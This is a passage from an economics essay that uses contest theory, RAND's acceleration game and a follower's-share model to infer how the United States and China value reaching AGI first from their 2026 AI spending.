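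| Chinese expected gain after costs | $56bn | 0 |

The ratio is the same in both contests, so we can infer relative valuations from it without knowing which contest is the right one. In the all-pay auction, though, it is a ratio of averages, and a single race might turn out very differently.

Discouragement is stronger in the all-pay auction. Doubling the American valuation would halve China's average spending to $89 billion and raise the chance that it stays out to 88 per cent. Average American spending would not change, because it depends only on China's valuation. Average total spending again can't exceed China's valuation, and it reaches that level only when the two sides agree on the size of the prize. In that case neither side expects to gain anything, because the race uses up the whole prize.

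The 76 per cent is more sensibly read as a rival's uncertainty about China's decision, which may have definite reasons behind it, than as Beijing setting its AI budget at random. Baye and colleagues support this reading by interpreting the all-pay auction as the limit of games in which players are slightly unsure about each other.

Even so, the all-pay auction fits China's behaviour badly. China is spending well over $100 billion this year, so it has entered the race, and the model predicts an average budget of $736 billion if it enters. The baseline gives less than a 4 per cent chance that China spends something but no more than $220 billion, which is roughly what it appears to be doing. A single observation can't refute a random model, and this one covers only one year of the race. But a steady budget of about a quarter of the rival's is what the lottery contest predicts, though it is also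 what one would see if most Chinese spending had other purposes.

### From spending back to valuations

The two conditions that gave each side's spending also work in reverse. Rearranged, they give the implied valuations:

- v_US = (x_US + x_CN)² / x_CN
- v_CN = (x_US + x_CN)² / x_US

The China Finance 40 Forum team's estimates for 2026, $840 billion for the United States and $220 billion for China, total $1,060 billion. The implied valuations are then $5.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion.

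These are close to the baseline's $6.07 trillion and $1.47 trillion, but the match means very little because it depends on the round figure of $20 trillion for being first. The ratio of the two amounts does not depend on that figure, so comparing the baseline's 4.1 with the 3.8 in these estimates is a slightly better test, although the 4.1 is only an illustration too.

Other estimates of spending give quite different answers.

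| Spending estimate for 2026 | United States | China | Implied American valuation | Implied Chinese valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Finance 40 Forum team | $840bn | $220bn | $5.1tn | $1.3tn |
| Rhodium | $800bn | $139bn | $6.3tn | $1.1tn |
| Capital Group | $791bn | $118bn | $7.0tn | $1.0tn |
| Goldman | $750bn | $100bn | $7.2tn | $1.0tn |
| The Economist, at its limits | $740bn | $74bn | $9.0tn | $0.9tn |

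American spending falls slightly from the top of this table to the bottom, yet the implied American valuation rises by three-quarters. A weaker rival is a reason to spend less, so if the United States spends $740 billion against a rival that spends only $74 billion, it must value the prize very highly. The estimate of how much Americans value AGI therefore depends mostly on how well analysts count Chinese spending. An analyst who missed half of China's spending would conclude that Americans were far more optimistic than they are.

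The inference also assumes that the whole race takes place in 2026. Both formulas scale with spending, so five years at the 2026 pace would imply $25.5 trillion and $6.7 trillion, before discounting the later years. The first figure exceeds the baseline's entire value of being first. The American firms in Capital Group's data will already have spent $1.2 trillion over 2025 and 2026, more than the $953 billion predicted in the baseline for the whole race.

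Comparing the two years is a harder test of the model. If each year is treated as a separate race, Capital Group's 2025 figures of $425 billion for the United States and $57 billion for China imply valuations of $4.1 trillion and $0.55 trillion. American spending then rose to $791 billion. Greater American optimism alone can't explain that increase, because if China's valuation had stayed at $0.55 trillion, total spending couldn't have exceeded that amount. The lottery contest can account for the rise only if China's valuation also nearly doubled within a year.

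Something did change in China, where Alibaba began to talk about superintelligence and the Five-Year Plan mentioned AGI. But those signals are weak evidence of a doubling. It seems more likely that American companies were responding to their customers and to one another, and that a model of a race between two countries leaves out much of what drives their budgets.

Inferring valuations from spending is less useful in the all-pay auction. If $840 billion and $220 billion were the average budgets, the United States would value the prize at $6.4 trillion and China at $1.7 trillion, but one race isn't enough to tell us the averages. In the model, any American budget up to China's valuation is equally likely, so an American budget of $840 billion shows only that China values the prize at that much or more.

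Baye and colleagues note that a gap in valuations in the formulas can equally represent a gap in ability, since a player who finds effort twice as costly behaves like one who wants the prize half as much. Treating the eightfold gap in computing power between American and Chinese companies as a gap in valuations would therefore make China look far more sceptical than the dollar figures do. If a Chinese dollar bought half as much computing as an American one (an invented figure), a fourfold gap in valuations would be enough to explain the eightfold gap in computing.

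### Do people spend as predicted?

Economists have tested the lottery contest many times with volunteers and small sums of money. In the first such experiment, which Millner and Pratt published in 1989, pairs of people competed for a prize of $8. In equilibrium, each would have spent $2. They spent significantly more on average, and some spent far more than others.

Most later experiments had similar results. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of players with equal valuations and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 per cent, and among those 28 it ranged from 10 to 256 per cent. In several studies the players lost money on average. A race between two countries is a milder case than most. Sheremeta's regression across the studies predicts an excess of about 22 per cent when there are two players,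 each has a budget equal to the prize, and opponents change from round to round.

Part of the excess spending seems to come from mistakes. A confused player who picks an amount at random will tend to spend more if the budget is larger. Sheremeta tested this with groups of four competing for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium was for each to spend 22.5. Players spent 29.3 on average with a budget of 60 and 21.0 with a budget of 40. In another experiment, the excess grew with the number of players, from 30 per cent with two to 61 per cent with four and 230 per cent with nine.

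People also like to win. After 30 rounds of one contest, Sheremeta asked the players to compete once more for a prize of zero, and told them they would still have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40 per cent of them spent something, and they had also tended to spend more in the earlier rounds. A government might likewise pay something merely to beat its rival. A modeller could add that to the valuation, but the valuation would then no longer be purely a belief about AI.

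The experiments in that review gave everyone the same prize. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, matched people of unequal ability. As the theory predicts, the weaker players spent less against a stronger opponent than against an equal. But the stronger players spent just as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal, when the theory predicts they would spend less. If American companies behave the same way, China's doubts reduce American spending by less than the lottery contest suggests, and the implied American valuations above are too high. This conclusion holds only if people respond to a smaller prize as they do to lower ability, which the theory assumes but the experiment did not test.

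The contests above assume that both sides care only about average payoffs, but attitudes to risk also matter. March and Sahm confirmed in a separate experiment that, with a large enough prize, a less able player who minds risk less can win at least as often as a stronger but more cautious opponent. If the Chinese state were more willing to gamble than American shareholders, it would spend more than its valuation justifies, and an observer would mistake that willingness for a higher valuation of the prize.

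The calibration can allow for overspending. If both countries overspend by 72 per cent, the implied American and Chinese valuations fall from $5.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion to $3.0 trillion and $0.8 trillion, and the ratio stays at 3.8. The ratio changes if they overspend by different amounts. American companies have larger budgets, and in laboratory experiments larger budgets go with more overspending. If the United States overspends by 72 per cent and China by 22 per cent, the implied valuations are $2.5 trillion and $0.9 trillion, and the ratio falls to 2.7. That is not far from the 2.1 implied by the midpoints of the two countries' belief ranges.

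Governments and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars have advisers and more than a few minutes to decide, so laboratory percentages are a poor guide to their behaviour. There is less evidence from real contests because, as Sheremeta notes, researchers can rarely measure effort outside the laboratory. Most field studies therefore test only whether spending moves in the predicted direction when the prize or the rivals change.

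## What follows if they disagree about when the prize arrives?

In the baseline, the American valuation is four times the Chinese one mainly because China doubts that AGI will come at all. Suppose instead that both sides give AGI the same probability and expect the same gain from being first, but disagree about the date. Size and probability then cancel out of the ratio of their valuations:

v_US / v_CN = e^(r × (T_CN − T_US))

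When only the expected dates differ, the ratio of the two countries' valuations depends on the discount rate and the number of years between those dates. If the United States expects AGI in five years, China expects it in ten, and both discount at 10 per cent, the American valuation is 1.65 times the Chinese one. The five-year delay lowers China's valuation as much as a 39 per cent smaller prize would.

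With the baseline's $20 trillion and a shared probability of 0.5, the lottery contest has the United States spending $1.43 trillion and China $0.86 trillion. The American chance of winning is 62 per cent. The whole race costs $2.3 trillion, nearly twice as much as in the baseline, because a China that doubts only the date is a stronger rival than one that doubts AGI altogether. (These figures, like all the worked ones below, are illustrations.)

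### How far apart would the dates have to be?

The lowest estimate of the spending ratio, 3.8, requires the American and Chinese dates to be about 13 years apart at a discount rate of 10 per cent, or 9 years apart at 15 per cent. Rhodium's ratio of 5.8 requires gaps of 18 and 12 years at the same rates. If Americans expect AGI in 2031, a 13-year gap puts the Chinese date at 2044, later than any date in the combined Chinese range. The midpoints of the two ranges, 2033 and 2037, are only four years apart, which gives a ratio of 1.5 at 10 per cent.

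An earlier American date would help a little. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few think it is already here. But even if every American investor shared Altman's target of 2028, the Chinese date would have to be 2041, near the end of its range.

The discount rate makes a large difference, and companies' own practice is some guide to it. *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses figures that about 3,000 companies have given to analysts on conference calls. On average, a company discounts at 3 percentage points above its cost of capital, the return that its lenders and shareholders require. For American companies, the margin had grown to 5 points by 2020. Most costs of capital in the data are between 7 and 10 per cent, so an American company might use 12 to 15 per cent, or roughly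 10 to 13 after 2 per cent inflation. The software company Intuit was at the top of that range in 2014, when it required 15 per cent from new projects and put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 per cent, according to slides for *Sticky Discount Rates*.

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) finds that many firms raise their discount rates to cover head-office costs that their project forecasts leave out, so part of the margin does not reflect impatience. This is a reason to keep the rate near 10 per cent, although AI is riskier than most projects and may justify a higher one. Even at 13 per cent, a ratio of 3.8 requires a ten-year gap between the expected arrival dates.

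The dates each side expects also affect how spending should change from year to year. If neither side revises its date, both valuations rise by 10.5 per cent a year as the dates approach, and the ratio between them stays the same. Capital Group's figures for 2025 and 2026, treated as two separate races, implied that the American valuation rose by 72 per cent and the Chinese one by 91 per cent. Dates alone could explain these rises only if, within one calendar year, AGI had come to seem 5.4 years closer to the Americans and 6.5 years closer to the Chinese.

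A fall in discount rates is not a good explanation either. Gormsen and Huber find that only a third of companies have a different discount rate after three to four years. Ball Corp, a large American company, was still using 9 per cent in 2015, although its cost of capital had dropped below 6 per cent.

### Whole-race totals and yearly budgets

The lottery contest predicts how much each side spends over the whole race, while analysts report spending by the year. A side that expects a late prize spends less in total and spreads it over more years. In the baseline, the United States spends $953 billion over five years, or about $191 billion a year, and China spends $231 billion over ten years, or about $23 billion a year. The United States therefore spends 4.1 times as much as China in total, but 8.2 times as much per year.

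Both yearly figures are far too low. For the United States to spend $840 billion a year, the value of being first would have to be about $88 trillion rather than $20 trillion. China would then spend $102 billion a year, which is less than half of the China Finance 40 Forum team's $220 billion but close to Goldman's $100 billion.

Dividing a total by the number of years ignores that money spent later costs less in today's terms. If each side spends the same amount every year and the contest's totals are present values, the budgets are $242 billion and $37 billion, a ratio of 6.6. Matching $840 billion then takes a prize of $69 trillion. If budgets instead grow by the discount rate each year, this year's ratio returns to 8.2.

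Disagreement about timing explains the spending gap much better with yearly budgets. The table shows how far apart the two sides' expected dates for AGI would have to be to produce each spending ratio, if they agreed about everything else and the United States expected AGI in five years.

| How the spending is counted | Ratio of 3.8, at 10% | Ratio of 3.8, at 15% | Ratio of 5.8, at 10% | Ratio of 5.8, at 15% |
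|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-race totals | 13.4 years | 8.9 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| Totals divided evenly by years | 5.7 years | 4.6 | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| Equal yearly budgets, with later ones discounted | 7.4 years | 6.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |

The ranges for the two countries' beliefs easily allow a gap of six or seven years between their expected AGI dates, so one can reasonably argue that the ratio of this year's budgets reflects those dates. Treating 2026 as the whole race, however, requires assuming that China expects AGI in the mid-2040s.

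The yearly figures are inconsistent, however, because each side counts the other's spending up to a different date. The United States worked out its best budget by assuming that China would spend $231 billion before the race ended, but if the race ends in 2031, as Americans expect, China will have spent only half of that. China assumed that the United States would spend $953 billion, but if the race lasts until 2036 and the Americans keep spending at the same pace, they will have spent $1.9 trillion.

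The problem goes away if each side instead chooses a yearly budget and expects to pay it until the date it thinks the prize will arrive. Whenever the race ends, a side's share of all the money spent equals its share of the yearly budgets, so the two sides agree on the odds and differ only about how long they will be paying. Dividing the American valuation of $6.07 trillion by five years of payments gives $1.21 trillion, and dividing China's $1.47 trillion by ten years gives $147 billion. Using these amounts as the valuations in the lottery contest gives yearly budgets of $117 billion for the US and $14 billion for China, again without discounting the later payments.

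The ratio is still 8.2, so the simplification did not affect it. But the budgets are about 40 per cent smaller, the American chance of winning rises from 80 to 89 per cent, and explaining investment of $840 billion a year now requires a prize of about $144 trillion. That is more than annual world output, but it is a one-off sum and still within the most optimistic forecasts of AGI.

All these versions assume steady or steadily growing budgets, but a country that expects the prize in 2036 may prefer to wait, then spend heavily near the end on better and cheaper chips. Tan points out that real options theory, which values the ability to invest later, predicts delay when a technology is this uncertain. Yet both countries are accelerating, which he explains by the fear of being second. If China is waiting, we can infer little from its present budget about how much it will spend in total.

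### When spending brings the date closer

Up to now each side's date has stayed the same however much anyone spends. Economists who study research races usually assume that effort brings the discovery forward. In the version by Loury (1979), each firm makes one outlay at the start, which sets its chance of making the discovery in any given year. If that chance is proportional to the outlay, his formula for the American expected gain becomes

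W × x_US / (x_US + x_CN + k) − x_US

Here W is the value of being first, and k is the discount rate divided by the yearly chance of discovery that each dollar buys. The formula is the same as in the lottery contest, except that delay affects the odds as a third competitor spending k would, and nobody gets anything if that competitor wins. A side that thinks AI progress is hard to buy has a larger k.

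Suppose W is $10 trillion for both sides (the baseline's $20 trillion times 0.5) and both discount at 10 per cent. Americans think each trillion dollars adds 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of AGI, so their k is $2 trillion. The Chinese think it adds 2.5 points, so their k is $4 trillion. In equilibrium the United States spends $2.4 trillion and China $1.6 trillion. At that total of $4 trillion, Americans expect AGI in five years on average and the Chinese in ten.

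With the same dates as before, the spending ratio is 1.5 instead of 1.65, and the race costs $4 trillion instead of $2.3 trillion. The gap narrows partly because a prize with a random arrival date is worth more than one with a fixed date equal to the average, especially to the side with the longer wait. The pessimistic side also has more reason to spend, because its spending brings the prize sooner as well as improving its odds of winning. Disagreement about dates therefore explains even less of the spending gap if whole-race totals are the right measure.

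Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, describes the more common version, in which firms spend continuously until one succeeds. In his model the chance of success at any moment depends only on effort at that moment, so each firm keeps its effort constant throughout the race. Racing is expensive here too. In an example where the winner takes everything and the race lasts three years on average, each firm puts in nearly twice the effort the two would choose together.

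Past spending seems to matter in AI, because a company keeps its data centres and its researchers' experience from one year to the next. If it didn't matter, as assumed above, analysts would be right to compare yearly budgets, because money spent in 2024 would have no effect on who wins in 2027. Doraszelski's earlier *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003) lets past effort count, though knowledge may fade over time. In that model, a firm tends to cut its spending as its knowledge grows, and the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. China hasn't reached that point, since it spends far less than the United States. But the two firms in the model agree about everything and differ only in their starting knowledge, so the result may not hold for a follower that expects a late prize, which might never catch up.

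He also gives the example of Celera Genomics, which in 1998 challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. The project responded by moving its target from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999, but Celera, which had started as the underdog, completed a draft in 2000 and won. If Chinese planners responded to American laboratories in the same way, a gap in expected dates might close within a year or two.

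Even models built around timing tend to leave out disagreement about when the prize arrives. In *Distributional Competition* (2026), firms choose how likely they are to make a breakthrough at each possible date, and the first to succeed wins a prize that all firms discount at the same rate.

### RAND's game

In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace instead of setting a budget. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first.

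In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, in which case the countries collect returns on their progress so far. The table shows what one country receives.

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff when AGI arrives | Return in each earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.5A + 0.5B | C |
| Normal | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | E |
| Accelerated | Normal | (1 − x)A + xB − c | F |
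| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | D |

When the countries play only once, the returns in the last column don't apply. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, so it might as well accelerate too. If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If the gain is larger than c, both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, there are two equilibria, one with both at the normal pace and one with both accelerating, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

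Over many rounds, a country that sticks to one pace receives its payoff when AGI arrives plus p / (1 − p) times its return per round, because p / (1 − p) is the average number of rounds before AGI. Both countries keeping to the normal pace is an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Restraint is easier when AGI is far off, when accelerating earns less in the meantime than keeping to the normal pace, when the advantage of being first is small, and when the danger is large.

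Unlike the valuation formula, Abraham and colleagues' game does not reduce A for each round that passes, so a late AGI is worth as much as an early one. A long wait matters because the country lives with the consequences of its pace for more rounds. In this game, accelerating changes who is likely to get to AGI first, but it does not make AGI arrive sooner.

### Letting the chance of arrival differ

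Suppose the two countries hold different values of p. In this invented example, A − B is 10, x is 0.3 and c is 1. Accelerating lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 in every round before AGI, whatever its rival does, so C − F and E − D are both 0.2. The United States puts p at 0.8, so on average it expects AGI in the fifth round, after four rounds without it. China puts p at 0.95, so on average it expects AGI in the twentieth round, after 19 without it.

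Accelerating adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, a gain worth 2. For the United States, four rounds at 0.2 cost 0.8. If China keeps to the normal pace, American acceleration also brings on the shared risk of 1, for a total of 1.8, still slightly less than 2. If China accelerates, the risk is there anyway, so the United States weighs only the 0.8 against the gain. It therefore accelerates in either case. For China, 19 rounds at 0.2 cost 3.8, so it keeps to the normal pace whatever the United States does.

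If both countries had the same p, they would have the same best choices in this game. Different beliefs about timing are enough to produce a one-sided race, even when the prize, the danger and the countries' abilities are the same. Roussel and colleagues also find one-sided outcomes, but in the opposite direction. In one of their cases, the country in front pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the one behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

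While the United States is accelerating, China would also accelerate if it came to expect AGI within about 11 rounds, since ten rounds of costs at 0.2 add up to 2. If the United States kept to the normal pace, China would have to weigh the shared risk as well, and would accelerate only if it expected AGI within about six rounds.

The one-sided race appears only when accelerating costs between about 0.11 and 0.25 a round. Below that range China accelerates too, and above it the United States also holds back. If accelerating made money before AGI instead of costing money, both countries would accelerate, however late they expected AGI.

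The length of a round also matters, and Abraham and colleagues don't specify it. If a round is a year, China's 20-round wait lasts until 2046, compared with ten years in the baseline. With an average wait of ten years, China would be just inside the threshold and would accelerate.

A constant chance per round also describes people's beliefs poorly. With yearly rounds, p = 0.95 gives a 62 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, which is inside the combined Chinese range of 30 to 70 per cent. But p = 0.8 gives 99 per cent, well above the American range. If the American chance by 2045 is set at 70 per cent, the middle of its range, the average wait is 16 rounds, and the United States would then keep to the normal pace too. The formula can't represent an investor who thinks AGI will probably come around 2031 but might never come.

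### Whether threats can work

A country that can react to its rival's past choices has another reason for restraint. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy called a grim trigger, in which both countries keep to the normal pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. It sustains restraint if

c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

With the figures above, the American side of this calculation is 1.8 against 0.4. So the United States would hold back if it expected China to retaliate, even though it would accelerate if its choice had no effect on China's.

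But China wouldn't retaliate if it expected AGI in 20 rounds, because it would lose 3.8 by doing so and gain only 2. Abraham and colleagues say in a footnote that their calculation assumes a country prefers to accelerate once its rival has done so permanently, and that assumption fails here. Since each side knows the other's beliefs, the United States would ignore the threat.

If China expected AGI in ten rounds, retaliation would cost it 1.8, its threat to retaliate would be credible, and both countries could keep to the normal pace. They could also end up in an all-out race, because both outcomes are equilibria. Taking AGI more seriously could therefore lead China to make restraint possible, whereas in the lottery contest it only makes the race more expensive.

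A threat to retaliate can also work only if each country can detect when the other has stopped cooperating and sped up, according to Abraham and colleagues.

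## What changes if applications pay in the meantime and followers can copy?

The calculations so far assume that all AI spending is aimed at reaching AGI first, and the baseline assumes that each side gains $20 trillion by winning rather than losing. Neither assumption suits a country that mainly wants AI for its factories and shops. Applications earn money whoever reaches AGI first, and if the loser can copy the winner's technology a few months later, it gives up little by losing.

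### Race money and application money

Suppose, using invented shares, that ordinary customers justify half of American AI spending and 80 per cent of Chinese spending, and that the rest is a bet on being first. By the China Finance 40 Forum team's totals, race spending would then be $420 billion of America's $840 billion and $44 billion of China's $220 billion. The ratio of American to Chinese spending is 3.8 for the totals but would be 9.5 for the race alone.

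In the lottery contest, those amounts imply that the United States values the prize at $4.9 trillion and China at $0.5 trillion. The American value is close to the earlier $5.1 trillion because its rival is now much weaker, while the Chinese value falls by more than 60 per cent.

The table shows the ratio of American to Chinese race spending for other splits of the same totals.

| Share of American spending that is for the race | Chinese race share 10% | Chinese race share 20% | Chinese race share 50% |
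|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 19.1 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 75% | 28.6 | 14.3 | 5.7 |

This arithmetic assumes that a data centre built for customers is useless in the race, but the same chips can often both serve customers and train models. If all computing helps a country win, regardless of why it was bought, the contest again depends on total spending. The implied valuations then return to $5.1 trillion for America and $1.3 trillion for China, provided that each country spends at least a little more than its customers justify. If customers justify all of China's $220 billion, the $1.3 trillion is only an upper limit, and China may not value the race at all.

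In the lottery contest, the last dollar invested has to bring in exactly one dollar, and customers may also repay part of it. Suppose they repay 50 cents of the last American dollar and 80 cents of the last Chinese dollar. The race then has to return only the remaining 50 and 20 cents. The implied valuations fall to $2.6 trillion for the United States and $0.3 trillion for China, and their ratio is again 9.5.

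### How much do customers justify?

The most direct evidence would be how much computing goes into training new models and how much into inference, which means running finished models for users. None of the spending estimates above separates the two.

If data centres last five years and investors want 15 per cent a year, the $840 billion American build-out has to bring in about $250 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend about $47 billion a year on serving customers, which would cover about a fifth of that if it all went to the owners of data centres. On the same terms, China's $160 billion of capex would need about $48 billion a year. Morgan Stanley estimates this year's Chinese consumer AI revenue at about $8 billion, a sixth of the requirement. Other customers add to both figures, but existing data centres already serve today's users, so only growth in demand can justify new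 ones. This rough comparison gives no evidence that customers are paying for a larger share of the build-out in China.

Evidence on Chinese demand for AI is mixed. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times reports that some clips from ByteDance's video-making AI take ten hours to process, and that Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud unit ration services that sell out within minutes. Yet Chinese businesses' entire IT budgets are less than a tenth of what American firms spend on software. If AI spending were proportional to business software budgets, America would outspend China by more than ten to one even if the two countries had identical beliefs about AGI.

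A large gap also existed before the current boom. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report, that American AI firms spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023. If ordinary demand still produces that ratio, and applications explain 60 per cent of Chinese spending, or $132 billion, then they explain $660 billion of American spending. That leaves $180 billion of American spending and $88 billion of Chinese spending for the race, a ratio of about 2. At 70 per cent, the two countries spend about the same on the race. The 80 per cent in the opening example is impossible on this assumption, because American spending on applications would exceed total American spending.

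The five-to-one ratio also reflects more than demand, since American export controls on chips began in late 2022 and some of the 2023 spending was already for the race. But it comes from observed budgets, so 9.5 looks like a high estimate of the ratio of race spending. The best evidence for a high estimate is the number of companies trying to build AGI. Dozens of American firms are thought to be doing so, according to The Economist, while Xu Qi, a Communist Party official at the Shanghai AI Association, knows of fewer than ten in China.

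It is also unclear whether China is better at applications. According to CSIS, Chinese policy rests on the theory that models built for particular commercial uses will pay off sooner than frontier models and that cheap models will win customers in developing countries. CSIS compares three surveys of adoption. In one from July 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 per cent of American ones. A McKinsey survey from March 2025 found the two regions nearly level, at 56 and 57 per cent. By Microsoft's count in November 2025, 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese people used AI, against 26.3 per cent of Americans. China's clearest lead is in factory robots, of which it had about two million in 2024, five times as many as the United States.

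The two kinds of spending also overlap. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that frontier ability matters less in consumer products but is essential in business software, where a more capable model makes customers more productive and brings in more revenue. A company that sells to businesses therefore has a reason to build frontier models even if it doesn't expect AGI.

### The follower's share

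A race is also worth less to a country that expects to do well after losing it. Let G be what a country expects to gain if it wins, after allowing for probability and delay, and let f be the follower's share, the fraction of G that it would get by copying or buying the technology after a loss. If it spends x and wins with probability s, its expected gain is

s × G + (1 − s) × f × G − x = f × G + s × (1 − f) × G − x

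The country gets f × G whether it wins or loses, so only the remaining (1 − f) × G is worth racing for. In the RAND game of Abraham and colleagues, the follower's share f is B divided by A. The baseline's $20 trillion already excludes what the loser gets, but the two countries may expect very different values of f.

Suppose the two countries agree completely about AGI. Each expects a gain of $20 trillion from winning, a probability of 0.5 and an arrival in five years, so G is $6.07 trillion for both. The United States expects nothing if it loses (f = 0). China expects to recover 80 per cent (f = 0.8), so it values the race at $1.21 trillion, one-fifth of the American figure. In the lottery contest the United States spends $842 billion over the whole race and China $168 billion. (The American figure matches this year's actual spending only by coincidence.)

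Confidence in fast following therefore has the same effect on China's spending as scepticism about AGI. A China that expected nothing from losing but put the probability of AGI at 10 per cent would spend exactly as much as one that put it at 50 per cent and expected to catch up quickly.

The table shows how large a follower's share China would have to expect to explain different spending ratios in the lottery contest, if the United States expects nothing from losing. In the last column, the two countries also differ in their beliefs about AGI. These beliefs are set at the midpoints of the ranges above, which give a spending ratio of 2.1 on their own.

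| Spending ratio | Same beliefs about AGI | Midpoint beliefs about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 5.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 9.5 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

A modest difference in beliefs, combined with a follower's share of about one-half, is enough to explain the lowest estimate of the gap. This explanation is more plausible than a 13-year disagreement about dates.

The two explanations predict different reactions to policy. Goujon and colleagues report that the US government is considering penalties for large-scale copying of American models. In this model, if China is a confident follower and such penalties cut its follower's share from 0.8 to 0.5, its valuation of the race would rise to $3.03 trillion. Its spending would quadruple to $674 billion, if it could get the chips, and American spending would rise by 60 per cent to $1.35 trillion. A sceptical China that never counted on copying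 would not react.

### How far behind are the followers?

The follower's share for a country depends partly on how long that country would have to wait. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one index of model ability. For models released up to December 2025, it finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

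In a newer comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight (downloadable) models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months, not four.

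Some of this difference may come from how analysts define a lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, so Kimi's lag is eight months measured against GPT-5 and five measured against Gemini 3 Pro. The commentator prefers to fit smooth lines to the leaders' and followers' scores and compare those. The scores themselves are still uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a leading American model released three days later.

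The same gap between models looks smaller as a percentage than as months of progress. An AI-generated digest of Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The Economist rated Moonshot's K3, released in July, as 95 per cent as clever as Anthropic's Fable 5. On Epoch's index, a score 5 per cent below 155 is about 8 points lower, or seven months of progress at the recent pace.

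If the follower gets everything the winner gets, only later, the lag determines the follower's share, f. For a gain that continues indefinitely and a discount rate of 10 per cent, a seven-month delay gives f = 0.94, so being first is worth only 6 per cent of the total gain. For the American valuation of $5.1 trillion to be right, Americans would have to expect a total gain of $90 trillion in today's money. Some people do expect that much, but it is more likely that Americans who spend to win think they are buying more than a seven-month head start.

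### What copying can and cannot deliver

Chinese developers catch up partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This saves much of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch, and The Economist calls it free-riding on American spending. Goujon and colleagues list other ways to catch up, including renting foreign computers and smuggling chips, and conclude that nobody can yet tell how much of China's progress depends on American inputs. This matters for forecasting f because a follower who relies on access to the leader's models can lose that access.

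Some of the progress is clearly China's own. Moonshot reports that a new design feature in K3 makes training about 25 per cent more efficient for less than 2 per cent more computing. It published the method, so American laboratories can copy it. American firms can also use China's open-weight models, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, compared with 31 per cent for American ones. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. So the American follower's share is probably above zero. If it were 0.5 while China's was 0.8, the ratio of their valuations would be 2.5 instead of 5.

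Cheap copies also reduce what the winner can earn. K3 costs 70 per cent less to use than Fable 5, and companies that send routine work to cheap Chinese models can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90 per cent, according to Goujon and colleagues. The 90 per cent figure comes from one company's account of switching models, so it is closer to a best case than an average. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, nearly halved its AI spending with a mix of measures that included Chinese models. Customers keep those savings, and a leader who expects to lose routine business this way should put a lower commercial value on winning.

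Followers that release open-weight models earn little from them, and some Chinese developers have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate a paid licence. If the next models need much more computing, a follower with little revenue may find it harder to keep up. A more closed Chinese model would also lose some of its appeal to foreign customers.

Waiting does the most harm in security. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Goujon and colleagues expect China to have an equivalent within months, but until then Chinese organisations can't repair the flaws that only Mythos can find. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency". He sells protection against such attacks, though the argument doesn't depend on his commercial interest. A government that cares mainly about productivity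 might reasonably expect f to be 0.9, while its security services expect it to be much lower, and the national figure would depend on whose view prevails.

### When does a lead feed on itself?

Everything above assumes that the lag stays roughly constant. American laboratories expect it to grow once AI speeds up AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study by Sytsma (2026), can help us think about when that would happen. Its model tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is the difference in how many computers they have to run it on. When investment responds slowly, the model also tracks a gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine the gap in income per person.

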